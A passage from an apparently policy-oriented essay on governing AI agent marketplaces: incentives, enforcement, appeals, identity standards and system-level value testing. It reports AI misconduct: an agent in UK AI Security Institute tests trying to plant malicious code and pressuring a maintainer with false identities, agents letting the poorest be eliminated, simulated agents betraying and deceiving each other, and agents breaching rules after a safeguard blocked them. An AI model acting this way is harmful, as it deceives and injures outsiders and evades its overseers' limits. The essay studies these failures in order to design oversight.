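Huang and colleagues emphasise the gap of about 60 points between selfish and prosocial agents under an enforced contract. When the game had no hidden effort, the gap shrank to 16 points and was not statistically significant. This supports their view that prosocial agents matter most where contracts can't cover what agents do.

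But most developers won't instruct their agents to be purely selfish. Agents given neither the selfish nor the prosocial instruction went from 9.2 to about 88 once they had a contract, which closed most of the gap, and enforcement made little difference. The prosocial result is also nearly guaranteed, because the researchers told those agents to maximise the group's payoff and then measured that payoff.

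In the fishing simulation, the most prosocial groups caught about 120 units more than the least prosocial ones, and their ponds lasted about four months longer. Unenforced contracts added about 32 units when the fish population grew predictably. Enforced contracts reduced the catch by 28 units, because the agents set limits that were too low and seldom renegotiated them. This is evidence against letting agents write rigid rules for themselves, but weaker evidence against rules from a competent designer.

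Prosocial agents are also vulnerable to selfish ones. Huang and colleagues found that a single selfish agent could cause the fishing community to collapse, and they suggest that agents verify one another's code before cooperating. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* points out that prosocial prompts and training help only when model providers and users choose to use them. A seller who can earn €60 by hiding a defect may choose not to use them.

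Some results are more encouraging. Hsing, Zheng and colleagues (2026) report in *You Only Align Once* that one aligned agent can spread cooperative behaviour to untrained agents by talking to them. Letting agents cut their links to defectors may also help. Cooperation rose from 0.19 to 0.85 when Fu and colleagues allowed this in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026). Incentives may not need to be permanent. *Adaptive Mechanism Design* (2018) describes a planning agent that steered learning agents towards cooperation, and in certain games the cooperation remained stable after the planner was switched off.

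Adding total welfare to an agent's objective would not be enough on the marketplace, though. Hiding the worn battery gives the seller €60 more and leaves the buyer €60 worse off, so total welfare stays the same. An agent that maximises *u* + λ*W* would still hide the defect, however large λ is. Huang and colleagues note that maximising total welfare can produce unfair outcomes, and they chose games in which this problem doesn't arise. The operator would need agents whose objectives also include honesty or fairness.

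Incentives and good dispositions work best together. The operator can't verify what every agent cares about, so it needs penalties for serious breaches. But penalties can't make an agent volunteer something that no norm mentions.

### Who oversees the enforcer

Whoever runs a governance graph has a lot of power. On the marketplace, the operator would write the norms, decide what counts as evidence and keep the deposits. It would profit from accusing small sellers and have reason to overlook breaches by large sellers who bring in most of its fees.

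The graph limits this power in some ways. The Controller can impose only penalties that the manifest allows, and each log entry includes a cryptographic fingerprint of the manifest, so an outsider can tell if somebody has changed the rules. Pierucci and colleagues would also give human regulators a dashboard showing each agent's status and history. However, the log shows which rule the Controller applied, not whether the evidence was correct. The operator could also replace the whole log if nobody else had a copy, so somebody independent should receive a copy of each entry as it is made.

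An outside auditor should also check the detector. For instance, the auditor could sell 50 laptops with known defects and 50 sound ones through ordinary accounts, then see which sellers the operator accuses. This would give rough estimates of the detection rate and the false accusation rate, which the operator also needs to set its fines. Paying forfeited deposits to the buyers who lost money would remove the operator's direct reward for accusing sellers.

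A supervisor also needs supervision. The chain should end with people, such as a court or a regulator, who can take away the operator's power to punish. Sellers also provide a check if they can easily move to another marketplace, though a weak one if most buyers use only this marketplace.

### False accusations and appeals

Even an accurate detector can accuse many innocent agents if breaches are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 sellers hide a defect, and the operator catches 30 per cent of them but wrongly accuses 1 per cent of the honest sellers. It accuses 15 guilty sellers and about 10 innocent ones, so around 4 in 10 accusations are wrong.

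Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set their Oracle to avoid false accusations, even if that meant missing some early collusion. The Controller also refused 244 requests for suspension because the firm had not shown signs of coordination for long enough. These precautions make sense because innocent behaviour can look like collusion. For example, a firm may specialise because it makes one product more cheaply.

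The graph lets a penalised firm recover its standing by changing its behaviour, but makes no provision for a firm that did nothing wrong. A wrongly accused firm can only wait for the penalty to expire or earn credits by changing conduct that was innocent. Meanwhile, its rival can see the firm's status in the public notices. The log would help in a dispute, but someone would still need to decide the outcome.

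An appeal also needs a rule for whether the written norm or the software that enforces it prevails when they differ. Huang and colleagues had a coding agent turn written contracts into software, and they recognise that the software may not match the text. They drew on an existing approach, the Ricardian contract, in which courts settle disputes by the human-readable text. The marketplace operator should likewise decide appeals by the written norm. If its software treats a factory-refurbished battery as a hidden defect and the written norm does not, the seller should win.

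The operator could hold a disputed deposit for 14 days, show the seller the evidence, and let a person outside the enforcement team decide. Agents can easily file thousands of appeals, so the operator may need to charge a small fee and return it when an appeal succeeds. Appeals will also free some guilty sellers, but correcting mistakes justifies the modest increase in fines needed to offset this. If 10 per cent of the guilty sellers who are caught escape on appeal, the effective detection rate falls from 30 to 27 per cent, and the minimum fine for a breach worth 10 rises from 33.3 to 37.

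### Choosing a means for each norm

The operator should build a norm into the system if it controls the act in question and can define that act without blocking much legitimate trade. If it can only discover breaches afterwards, it should estimate the gain from a breach and the detection rate, then calculate the fine needed to deter breaches. Penalties are a good choice if sellers can afford that fine and the operator can collect it. Otherwise the norm depends mainly on the agents' dispositions, which the operator can influence by testing agents before admitting them and explaining the reasons for its norms.

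| Marketplace norm | Main means | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the buyer's address until she has paid | Build in | The operator holds the address |
| Stay within the buyer's maximum price | Build in | Software can check every payment |
| Disclose known defects | Penalties | Inspectors can find defects after delivery |
| Do not coordinate prices | Warnings, then rising fines | The evidence is a pattern that innocent sellers may also show |
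| Do not reveal a buyer's limit outside the marketplace | Disposition, with a penalty if somebody proves a breach | The operator will rarely find out |
| Mention anything else that a buyer would obviously want to know | Disposition | No list of duties can cover every case |

Suppose the leaked spending limit is worth €40 to another seller and the operator discovers 2 per cent of leaks. To deter leaks, a fine would have to exceed €2,000, far more than most people selling a used laptop would risk. The operator would do better to limit how many agents learn the figure.

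The harm matters as well as the detection rate. The operator could probably catch most sellers who misuse a buyer's address, but they would still know the address after being fined.

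## Putting norms into shared technical standards

The marketplace operator can require selling agents to disclose defects, but other firms have to build agents that follow the requirement. If ten firms make selling agents and ten make buying agents, and each pair of seller and buyer firms agrees on its own way to report a worn battery, they need 100 arrangements. With one shared format, each of the 20 firms builds it once. Their agents probably trade on other marketplaces too, and a norm is harder to follow and easier to misread when every marketplace words it differently.

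Penalties also depend on shared specifications. If every developer proves an agent's identity in its own way, the operator will struggle to recognise a seller who returns under a new name.

Standards for agents can specify an interface, a process or behaviour. An interface standard covers how agents exchange messages and prove their identity. A process standard covers how an organisation handles values while it designs a system. A behaviour standard would cover what an agent may do to others. A selling agent that cheats a buyer by claiming a worn battery is in good condition may still conform to an interface standard, if its message is correctly formatted and its identity is verified. Its developer may also conform to a process standard.

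### How agents exchange messages

Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to connect language models to outside tools and data. An agent's software requests a list of tools from a server, which returns each tool's name, description and required inputs. The model picks a tool, and the software sends the call to the server and returns the result to the model. A selling agent could use MCP to look up a laptop's repair history or create a listing.

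MCP relies on older standards for permissions, as Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The main one is OAuth, which lets a person give a program limited access to an account without sharing the password. MCP's developers also tell implementers to get the user's consent before a tool runs, but concede in the specification that the protocol can't enforce this.

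The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and later gave to the Linux Foundation, connects agents to one another. Each agent publishes an "agent card" that lists its skills, its address and how other agents can log in. Another agent can then send it a task and track the task's status, such as in progress, waiting for more information, finished or failed. Neither agent has to reveal its instructions or tools, which suits competitors. A2A also allows extensions, and an agent can declare on its card that others must support a particular one. The marketplace operator could therefore publish an extension that defines a defect statement and reject offers that arrive without one, though the protocol would not check whether the statement is true.

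Earlier standards went further. The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), founded in 1996, specified whole conversations as well as single messages. In its version of the contract net protocol, a buying agent announced what it wanted and set a deadline. Selling agents answered with a proposal or a refusal, and the buyer accepted some proposals and rejected the rest. A seller whose proposal was accepted was then committed to doing the work and reporting the result.

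FIPA also defined what each type of message meant. An agent was allowed to send an "inform" message only if it believed the content, so a selling agent that knowingly lied about a battery would violate the standard. But nobody outside an agent could check what it believed. In 1998, the computer scientist Munindar Singh argued for defining messages by their public, social meaning instead. If "the battery is sound" commits the seller to delivering a sound battery, an inspector can establish a breach without knowing what the seller believed. This matters even more for language models, whose beliefs are harder to identify than those of the programs FIPA was designing for.

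### How organisations handle values

IEEE 7000, which the engineering association IEEE published in 2021, sets out a process for addressing ethical concerns while designing a system. It has five parts:

1. Describe how the system will work and in what setting, and identify everyone it may affect, including people who never use it.
2. Find out which values matter to those people and rank them. The team considers benefits and harms, the effects on people's character, and duties.
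3. Turn the values into ethical requirements that the design must meet.
4. Design the system to meet those requirements, treating a failure to do so as a risk to be reduced.
5. Keep stakeholders informed about how the team is addressing their concerns, throughout the project.

For the marketplace, the process would involve the laptop's previous owner from the start. It would also document how "privacy" led to a particular requirement, such as hiding the buyer's address, so that an outsider could see why the requirement exists. But each organisation chooses which requirements to adopt, so two marketplaces could follow all five parts and reach opposite decisions about whether sellers may see a buyer's trading history.

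ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to an organisation as a whole. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and checks that govern the AI the organisation develops or uses. The organisation must assess risks, consider how its systems affect individuals and society, audit itself and correct problems. Independent bodies can certify that it does so.

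A certificate shows the marketplace operator that a developer has someone responsible for complaints and a procedure for handling them. This helps when a selling agent misbehaves and the operator needs the developer to respond. But the certificate covers the developer's management system, not each agent's conduct, so it would be weak evidence that an agent discloses defects.

### NIST's work on agent identity

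On 17 February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* lists three pillars:

- helping industry to develop agent standards, and the United States to lead in international standards bodies
- supporting open-source agent protocols that a community of developers maintains
- research on the security and identity of agents

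According to NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the agency looks for gaps in existing standards and writes voluntary guidelines to inform industry's own standards. Its research on identity covers interactions among agents and between agents and people.

The concept paper by Booth and colleagues came out shortly before the launch and became part of the initiative's work. It separates identification (which agent is this?), authentication (can it prove it?) and authorisation (what may it do?). It sought public comment on questions including how an agent can prove its authority to act for somebody, and how to limit an agent's access when nobody can fully predict what it will need. The proposed project concentrated on agents inside an organisation that can control them. It left external agents from untrusted sources for a possible later stage, although the marketplace consists almost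 entirely of such agents.

In August, NIST's *Back to the Future* drew on public comments to describe where current practice fails. Many people give agents their own passwords, so nobody can later tell whether the person or the agent acted. Others give agents long-lived access tokens, which work for anyone who steals them. Existing standards can fix part of this. For example, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession ties a token to a secret key, so a thief needs the key as well.

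More recent specifications address delegation. Rich Authorization Requests allow a specific permission, such as buying one laptop for at most €400, instead of general access to a payment account. Transaction Tokens, which are still in development, are meant to pass such limits from one agent to the next and narrow them along the way. A buying agent could not then give a helper a higher limit than its own, but the system would still have to track its helpers' combined spending.

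NIST considers consumer settings harder, because a business has little control over the identity of a customer's agent and may not be able to tell it from a person. The FIDO Alliance, an industry body for secure logins, is in the early stages of developing ways to bind an agent's credentials to its user. Until such a method is in use, the marketplace operator will have to issue its own credentials, and a suspended seller could sign up again with a new email address.

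On 27 October, NIST published ten principles for agent identity in Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*, every agent should have its own identity, traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and the agent should not be able to alter the record of its actions. The principles also cover consumer uses, which the February proposal had put off. Biometric Update reports that NIST says current standards and technology do not fully meet every principle. NIST plans demonstrations and a practice guide to close the gap.

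That guide is still to come. NIST's cybersecurity centre has released a summary of the comments it received and continues to invite more, according to NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term that US federal agencies now have to use for AI.)

### Agents that exceed their instructions

*NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?* (Parnes, December 2026) argues that a NIST safety playbook leaves victims dangerously exposed. NIST published the playbook, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, on 16 October with the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency.

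The agencies' guidance contains ten voluntary practices for preparing for incidents, detecting them, responding, recovering and reporting. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains the central definition. A "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise either its operator's limits on its task or its safeguards for human oversight. Unauthorised payments and unauthorised contact with outsiders can both count. If an attacker tricked the agent into acting, the agencies treat the action as instructed, so it is not the primary cause of a control incident.

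This definition of a control incident concerns an agent's departure from what its own operator wanted. It suits a laboratory that has lost control of an agent, but it would miss much of what goes wrong on a marketplace, which needs rules about what agents do to everyone else. If a seller tells his agent to hide a worn battery, the agent is following instructions, so there is no control incident. If two sellers' agents keep prices high without being told to, their owners may be delighted, and the agents may not have crossed any limit those owners set.

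Parnes's complaint has some merit, because the practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate agents, and evaluations can harm outsiders. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs. One agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer, who had never agreed to take part in the test, to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so 10 in 122 is not a failure rate for products on sale.

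The practices do include some help for outsiders. They recommend channels for reporting problems to the developer, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* lists confirming that an agent is contained before it resumes work among the steps. NIST also plans to revise its main guide to handling security incidents. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that one option is to add a separate part on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm. That could bring incidents like the one with the maintainer into mainstream guidance.

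### Whether any standard governs behaviour between agents

There appears to be no general standard yet for how one firm's agent must treat another firm's agent, or the people behind it. MCP and A2A govern messages, IEEE 7000 and ISO/IEC 42001 govern organisations, and NIST's published work covers identity, access and incidents. FIPA's rule against insincere messages came closest, but nobody could check whether agents followed it. Industry groups have kept their work similarly narrow. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) covers only identity and access, and expressly leaves out model training, content safety and broader governance.

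Forkast's *What is agent identity* reported that by mid-2026 no body had ratified a single standard even for agent identity. Settling identity first is reasonable, because nobody can hold an agent to a rule without knowing which agent broke it. But identifying an agent doesn't ensure that it behaves well. One reader replied under NIST's August post that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. For example, a selling agent with permission to describe the laptop can describe it falsely without any further permission.

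In its *Comment on NCCoE AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), the Box Commons, a little-known organisation, proposed to NIST that agents should need a certificate of safe behaviour before they may act in sensitive settings. This would make conduct a condition of access, which software can enforce. Somebody would still have to define the required behaviour precisely enough to test.

### A testable clause for the marketplace

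Technical standards conventionally use "MUST" for a requirement a product has to meet to conform, and "MAY" for an option. Labelling a requirement "MUST" doesn't make it testable, though. The Coalition for Secure AI requires organisations to model each agent as a distinct identity with its own lifecycle, governance and accountability. An auditor can check whether two agents share a login, but would find it harder to judge how much accountability is enough.

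For the disclosure of defects, the difficult word is "known", because nobody can see what an agent knows. A clause can get around this by referring to the information that the agent has received:

> Before a selling agent makes or accepts a binding offer for a used device, it MUST send the buyer's agent a signed defect statement in the marketplace's format. The statement MUST include every defect recorded in the information the agent has received about the device from its principal, the marketplace or any tool it has used. The agent MUST NOT contradict the statement during the negotiation. If it receives information about another defect before payment, it MUST send a corrected statement, and the buyer MAY withdraw.

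A tester can now give an agent a file showing that a battery has 60 per cent of its original capacity, let the agent negotiate, and check whether the figure appears in the statement in time. The clause also covers the pricing tools and translation services that an agent uses, since any output they send to the agent counts as received.

A seller could get around this requirement by telling his agent nothing. The operator therefore also needs to require the agent to ask the seller a fixed list of questions before listing a device, for instance about the battery, the screen and past repairs. The seller can still lie, but the record will then show that he lied and his agent did not, so the operator will know whom to fine.

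No single piece of evidence would be enough to show conformity.

| Evidence | What it would show | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Results of trial sales with defects in the agent's files | The agent discloses them under test conditions | Different conduct when real money is at stake |
| Signed, time-stamped messages from real sales | The statement came before the binding offer, and the agent stuck to it | Defects missing from the statement |
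| The information the agent received, kept for 90 days | The statement matches what the agent had been given | Anything the seller told it outside the recorded channels |
| Inspections of delivered devices | The statement matches the laptop | Whether the seller or the agent was at fault |

The standard also has to specify how many failures are acceptable. Suppose an agent must get through 300 trial sales without missing a defect. An agent that misses 1 per cent of defects would have only about a 5 per cent chance of passing (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), but an agent that misses one in a thousand would still fail about a quarter of the time. Allowing one miss would let more good agents pass, but also more bad ones. Engineers can calculate this trade-off, but buyers and sellers should have a say in how to make it.

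The certificate should name the version of the agent that the tester examined, including its underlying model and its standing instructions. Otherwise a developer could have a careful version certified and then sell a different one. A developer that updates its model every week will find it burdensome to retest each version, so the operator could accept a shorter test for small changes.

When a certified agent conceals a defect, other marketplaces would benefit from knowing. Eurasia Review argues for a common record of the agent's assignment, the boundary it crossed, the evidence, the steps taken to contain the problem, and the effects. For a hidden battery fault, the record would include the task of selling the laptop, the clause above, the two conflicting files, the suspended listing, and the buyer's €60 loss. If all marketplaces used the same fields, one in another country could see that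 the same version of the agent had failed twice before.

### Who should write the standards

NIST's case for letting industry lead is mainly practical. NIST warns that without confidence in agents and a way for them to work together, innovators may face a fragmented ecosystem and slow adoption. The firms that build agents know what is feasible, and they can revise a protocol within months, while legislation takes years. They are also likely to use a specification they helped write.

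This argument is convincing for interface standards because they are largely self-enforcing. Once enough developers have adopted a common message format, it is in the others' interest to adopt it too, because an agent that doesn't use it can't trade. A disclosure standard, however, gives developers a reason not to comply. If a seller can gain €60 by hiding a worn battery, a developer whose agents always disclose it will lose some customers to one whose agents don't. As more firms comply, buyers trust disclosures more, and a dishonest seller can gain more by exploiting that trust.

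Voluntary behaviour standards can still work if conformity is a condition of something developers want. The marketplace operator could admit only agents that meet the clause. Governments can do the same through purchasing rules or legislation. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, a high-risk system that follows the official European standards is presumed to meet the legal requirements those standards cover. This gives a technical committee's wording considerable legal weight, so it matters more who sits on the committee.

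Critics have reason to worry that these standards will neglect fairness. The three pillars of NIST's initiative concern adoption, security, interoperability and US leadership. NIST mentions human flourishing as an aim, but no pillar covers fairness or the people agents deal with. Companies are also prominent in the consultations. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) finds broad agreement that agents need their own verifiable identities, and lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare and Ericsson among the supporters. Several of these firms sell identity or security services. They may still be right about identity, but none of them has an obvious reason to work on whether a buying agent gets its owner a fair price.

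Others can take part in the process. The concept paper drew more than 600 responses, and more than 400 people from government, industry, academia, standards organisations and civil society took part in NIST's workshop on AI incidents, according to MeriTalk. But commenting on a draft gives people less influence than writing it. An occasional buyer won't spend two years in committee meetings to improve a clause on batteries, while a firm that sells agents can pay an engineer to do so. One remedy is to pay for representation. The EU, for instance, helps fund ANEC, which represents consumers in European standards bodies.

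The marketplace operator could divide the work according to who bears the consequences. Developers could design the format of the defect statement, since they will suffer if it is clumsy. A panel of buyers and sellers, paid for their time, could decide which defects the statement must cover and how many defects an agent may miss. Developers would complain that the panel doesn't understand what testing costs, and they should be able to present their figures to it. But if developers had the deciding vote, the firms whose agents miss the most defects would help set that limit.

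## Testing the whole system against its values

Before the marketplace opens, its operator should test the actual agents, norms and penalties as one system, under conditions that it didn't use when searching for the norms. The parts may fail to work together even if every selling agent has a certificate for disclosing defects and the operator has tuned the norms in a simulation.

### Planning the test

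The test has five steps:

1. Fix the value criteria, with a limit for each that the system has to meet.
2. Choose baselines. Running the same agents without the norms shows what the norms contribute, and running the same model alone shows what the group contributes.
3. Change one factor at a time, such as the models, the agents' roles, who can message whom, or a single norm.
4. Record separately what agents do, what they try to do and what they say.
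5. Repeat the runs, including some in which a few agents have instructions to cheat.

A test run should continue after a safeguard blocks an action. In Abdullah X's file-sharing experiment, the weaker software check blocked at least one forbidden action in 32 episodes, but in 8 of them the agent later committed a violation. Ending each run at the first block would have made all 32 look like successes.

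Comparing a group with a single agent also requires care over wording. *MAEBE* (2025) compared their moral judgements using a benchmark of 90 statements, with six versions of the instructions. The statements test whether everyone's welfare counts equally, even at a personal cost, and whether harming some people is acceptable for a greater good, which are two parts of utilitarianism. The researchers added questions inverted twice to check whether models were reacting to the phrasing. A group's moral reasoning could not be directly predicted from its models' individual answers, and peer pressure influenced the outcome even when a supervisor guided the group. But judgements about harm also shifted significantly with the framing of the question, both for single models and for groups. An operator who words the task differently for the group could therefore mistake an effect of wording for an effect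 of interaction.

### Changing a rule but not the agents

In *Institutional Red-Teaming*, Chen (2026) kept the agents and their task the same and changed only the prompt's rule for who bears the loss if the group fails. Three agents share 12 units of resources, often unequally, and have several rounds to contribute enough to reach a common target. Under four of the five rules, the game eliminates one agent after each failed round: the poorest, the richest, one chosen at random, or one that the agents vote out. Under the fifth, it eliminates nobody until the final round, then everybody if the group is still short of the target.

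Chen tried every rule with 19 ways of dividing the resources, 12 targets and seven language models, for a total of 33,924 games. The table shows the average percentage of agents eliminated for four of the models.

| Model | Everybody at the end | Random | Vote | Poorest | Richest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 41 | 16 | 18 | 48 | 9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 23 | 40 | 76 | 71 | 37 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0 | 9 | 8 | 15 | 22 |
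| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 21 | 47 | 46 | 58 |

The gap between the best and worst rules ranged from 22 to 58 percentage points, depending on the model. Eliminating the richest agent was the safest rule for Gemini 3 Pro and the most dangerous for Claude Haiku 4.5. Changing one factor at a time can miss such interactions between rule and model, so the operator should also test its final norms with every model that many sellers use, and with mixtures of those models.

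Eliminating the poorest agent was never clearly the safest rule for any model in any of the 228 combinations of resources and target. The rule gives the other agents a way to avoid contributing. If the agents hold 1, 5 and 6 units and the target is 10, the two richer ones could reach it together, but they can also contribute nothing and let the poorest be eliminated. One agent explained that giving nothing would keep another agent the poorest and get it eliminated.

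In a single-round version with GPT-5.1, naming the agent that would bear the loss raised the rate of targeted elimination from 22 to 81 per cent, although the payoffs were identical. Over repeated rounds, leaving the name out only delayed the targeting, because agents worked out the rule from who had been eliminated. A marketplace norm that makes the newest seller pay for unresolved claims could create a similar target, even if the operator never announced the norm.

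Which rule looked worst also depended on the baseline. Chen compared the language models with simulated cooperative agents that occasionally made random mistakes. GPT-5.1 lost more agents under voting (76 per cent) than when the poorest was eliminated (71 per cent). But its losses exceeded those of the cooperative agents by 67 points when the poorest was eliminated and by only 51 under voting. The cooperative agents also did badly under voting, which left less room for GPT-5.1 to do worse. This comparison shows how much better the agents could have behaved, but the operator should base its decision to open on the total harm.

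### Changing what one agent values

Agents on a marketplace read one another's messages, so the operator needs to know how far one agent's influence spreads. In *ValueFlow*, Liu, Liu and Shen (2026) measured this for 56 values from a survey by Schwartz. They wrote ten yes-or-no questions for each value, such as whether everyone should have the same opportunities. A language model scored how strongly the answers supported the value, from 0 to 10.

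To measure the susceptibility of one agent, the researchers showed it the answers of five others before it gave its own. They prompted some of the five to strongly endorse or reject the value, varied how many did so, and fitted a straight line to the results:

y = βx̄ + c

Here *x̄* is the average score of the five agents, *y* is the score of the agent that read their answers, and *c* is a constant. The slope β is the susceptibility. If β is 0.6 and *x̄* falls from 8 to 3, *y* falls by 3 points.

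For agents running on Qwen3-8B, β was about 1 for preserving one's public image and for detachment from worldly concerns. It averaged 0.70 for values related to stimulation and 0.68 for tradition, but only 0.47 for benevolence and 0.42 for universalism. Average β also varied by model, from 0.61 for Gemma 3 27B to 0.32 for Llama 3.3 70B. The content of the answers mattered more than their tone. Across ten values, agents' scores moved over a range of about 6.1 points when the others expressed the value, and 1.9 points when the others only sounded confident.

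When agents work in layers, each reading the previous layer's answers, the formula implies that a change is multiplied by β at every layer. After three layers, 94 per cent of the change would remain with a β of 0.98, 21 per cent with 0.59 and 2 per cent with 0.28. Liu and colleagues tested three values with these susceptibilities in such a network. As expected, the change persisted for the most susceptible value and faded within the first few rounds for the least susceptible.

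For a whole network, they changed the values of one agent and measured the effect on the agents that produce the final output:

SS = (1/n) Σ |yᵢ′ − yᵢ| / Δ

*SS* is the system's susceptibility, *n* is the number of final agents, *yᵢ* and *yᵢ′* are the scores of final agent *i* before and after the change, and Δ is the size of the change the researchers tried to cause. If they try to move one agent's score by 8 points and the scores of two final agents move by 2 and 0, *SS* is 0.125. Because *SS* is an average, it can be low even when one agent's score changes a lot. Across 60 configurations, the most affected final agent moved about 2.4 times as much as the average.

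Influence spread furthest from agents at the centre of a network and from those whose messages could reach many final agents. It spread less from an agent that also read many unaffected answers. Meshes had the highest average susceptibility, at 0.21, and trees the lowest, at 0.11. However, the networks had between 4 and 11 agents, and Liu and colleagues caution against comparing networks of different sizes. A simple formula using β and the network's layout explained only 12 per cent of the variation, so testers can use the layout to help choose where to test, but they still need to run the tests.

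The same thing happened in a more realistic task. Three agents planned, drafted and revised opinion pieces. Only the planner was instructed to value national security, and the other two were not told about the instruction. The final pieces scored 7 out of 7 for that value, compared with 4 without the instruction. On the marketplace, a pricing service that hundreds of selling agents consult could influence them in a similar way. The operator could run a test version of the service that recommends hiding defects and count how many sellers' agents follow the advice.

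The figures for particular values are less certain than the general pattern. Liu and colleagues asked people which answer to a question supported the value, and their answers matched the intended direction for 87 per cent of the questions sampled. One of the paper's examples appears to be scored the wrong way round, since it counts a yes to "Do you feel the need to control others?" as rejecting social power. If some of a value's questions are scored the wrong way round, real shifts partly cancel out and the value looks more stable than it is. Social power was among the least susceptible values, so that result needs checking.

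### Changing how many agents hold a value

A marketplace can also change because more of its agents hold a particular value, even if no individual agent behaves differently. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied this in CIVA, a simulated community of 25 agents running on GPT-4o. Each agent starts with about eight days' supplies and must use about one unit a day to survive. Agents earn supplies by working in one of three factories, which divide their output equally among their workers and are inefficient when they have few workers. Even at full capacity, the factories produce only 25 units a day in total. Agents can also send messages, give supplies away, merge factories, spend supplies to create a new agent, or attack one another. A successful attack eliminates the victim and transfers its supplies to the attacker.

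The researchers changed the agents' values through prompts. One prompt told agents to care for those close to them, for example, and its opposite told them to be indifferent to others' needs. The main measure was the average population over a run as a share of the starting population:

nAUP = (1/T) Σ Nₜ/N₀

where *Nₜ* is the population on day *t*, *N₀* is the starting population and *T* is the number of days. A community that starts with 25 agents and averages 20 scores 0.8.

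When every agent had the same prompt, removing benevolence or security made the population collapse quickly. Emphasising power or stimulation kept the population low, while conformity made little difference. Removing benevolence was a much bigger change than adding it, because GPT-4o already scored 5.5 out of 6 for benevolence on a questionnaire. The prompt to value benevolence raised the score only to 5.9, whereas the prompt to reject it lowered the score to 1.2.

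The researchers then gave a prompt to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of agents in communities of 15, with three runs at each level. Communities in which every agent had the benevolence prompt scored nearly twice as high as those in which three-quarters did, so the effects were not proportional to the share of agents prompted. The paper's main text puts the sharp change for removing benevolence at about 25 per cent of agents, but an appendix puts the sharp changes for benevolence at about 50 per cent. Three runs are too few to settle which is right. The operator should test several mixtures of honest and dishonest agents, but should not treat either figure as a safe limit.

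GPT-5 counted behaviours such as betrayal and deception in the logs. Both correlated strongly with emphasising power (0.87). In one case, an agent invited another to join an attack on a third, then attacked the agent it had invited. Zhang and colleagues describe such behaviour as emerging autonomously, but the power prompt had told agents to pursue dominance, so some of it was agents following instructions. Emphasising benevolence correlated with more sycophancy (0.79), a less obvious result.

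The effects of tradition show why the criteria have to be chosen before the results are seen. Emphasising tradition made supplies more equal and increased cooperation relative to betrayal, but it also reduced the population. Someone who chose the criterion afterwards could present tradition as either good or bad for the community.

### How many runs are enough

Suppose the operator runs 300 independent simulated markets and sellers coordinate their prices in none of them. The highest rate of coordination compatible with this result, at 95 per cent confidence, is the *p* for which

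(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives about 0.0099, or 1 per cent. Dividing 3 by the number of clean runs gives nearly the same answer, so showing that the rate is below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Three hundred sales in one market aren't independent, because sellers can learn from one another and a single dishonest tactic can spread to all of them. For failures that spread, each market counts as one run.

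Shared memory causes a similar problem. The operator might set up 30 groups of agents and run each group ten times, letting the agents remember earlier runs. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)r, where *m* is the number of runs per group and *r* is the correlation between them. If *r* is 0.5, the 300 runs count as only about 55 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to about 5.4 per cent. If every group repeated its first result, the bound would be 9.5 per cent. Agents can remember events within a run, as they would on the real marketplace, but the operator should clear their memories between runs.

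Runs that share a model or a scenario also provide less information than independent runs. The upper bound of nearly 1 per cent for breaches of Abdullah X's detailed written rule treats all 384 episodes as independent, but they came from only 96 scenarios, each run with four models. If the four models always behaved alike, the episodes would count as only 96 independent runs and the bound would be 3.1 per cent. The models did behave differently under other rules, so the right figure is probably between the two. Neither figure applies to an untested model that a seller might switch to later.

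### What the measurements can miss

A model's answers about its values can vary from one attempt to the next. In *Do LLMs Have Values?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) put 150,000 queries to each of 106 models and argue that a model's values are better described as a distribution than as a single score. In a separate check on a subjective task, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 gave inconsistent answers to more than half of the questions over five attempts, even on a setting meant to keep randomness low. A selling agent's answers to a questionnaire about honesty are therefore weak evidence of whether it will tell a buyer that a battery is worn.

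Agents' stated reasons can also mislead. In Chen's games, Gemini 3 Pro gave reasons based on rank or exploitation about equally often whether the rule eliminated the poorest or the richest agent (44 per cent under one rule and 48 per cent under the other). But the rule targeting the poorest eliminated 48 per cent of agents and the rule targeting the richest only 9 per cent, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed most of the difference.

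Using one language model to judge another is also risky because both may make the same mistakes. In *ValueFlow*, Qwen3-8B scored answers from agents that also ran on Qwen3-8B. Liu and colleagues checked a sample against human ratings and found an average difference of 0.8 points out of 10, which is small compared with the shifts they measured. For CIVA, people checked 30 of GPT-5's samples and found no errors, but that is compatible with an error rate of up to 9.5 per cent. Zhang, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the judge and the agents may share biases.

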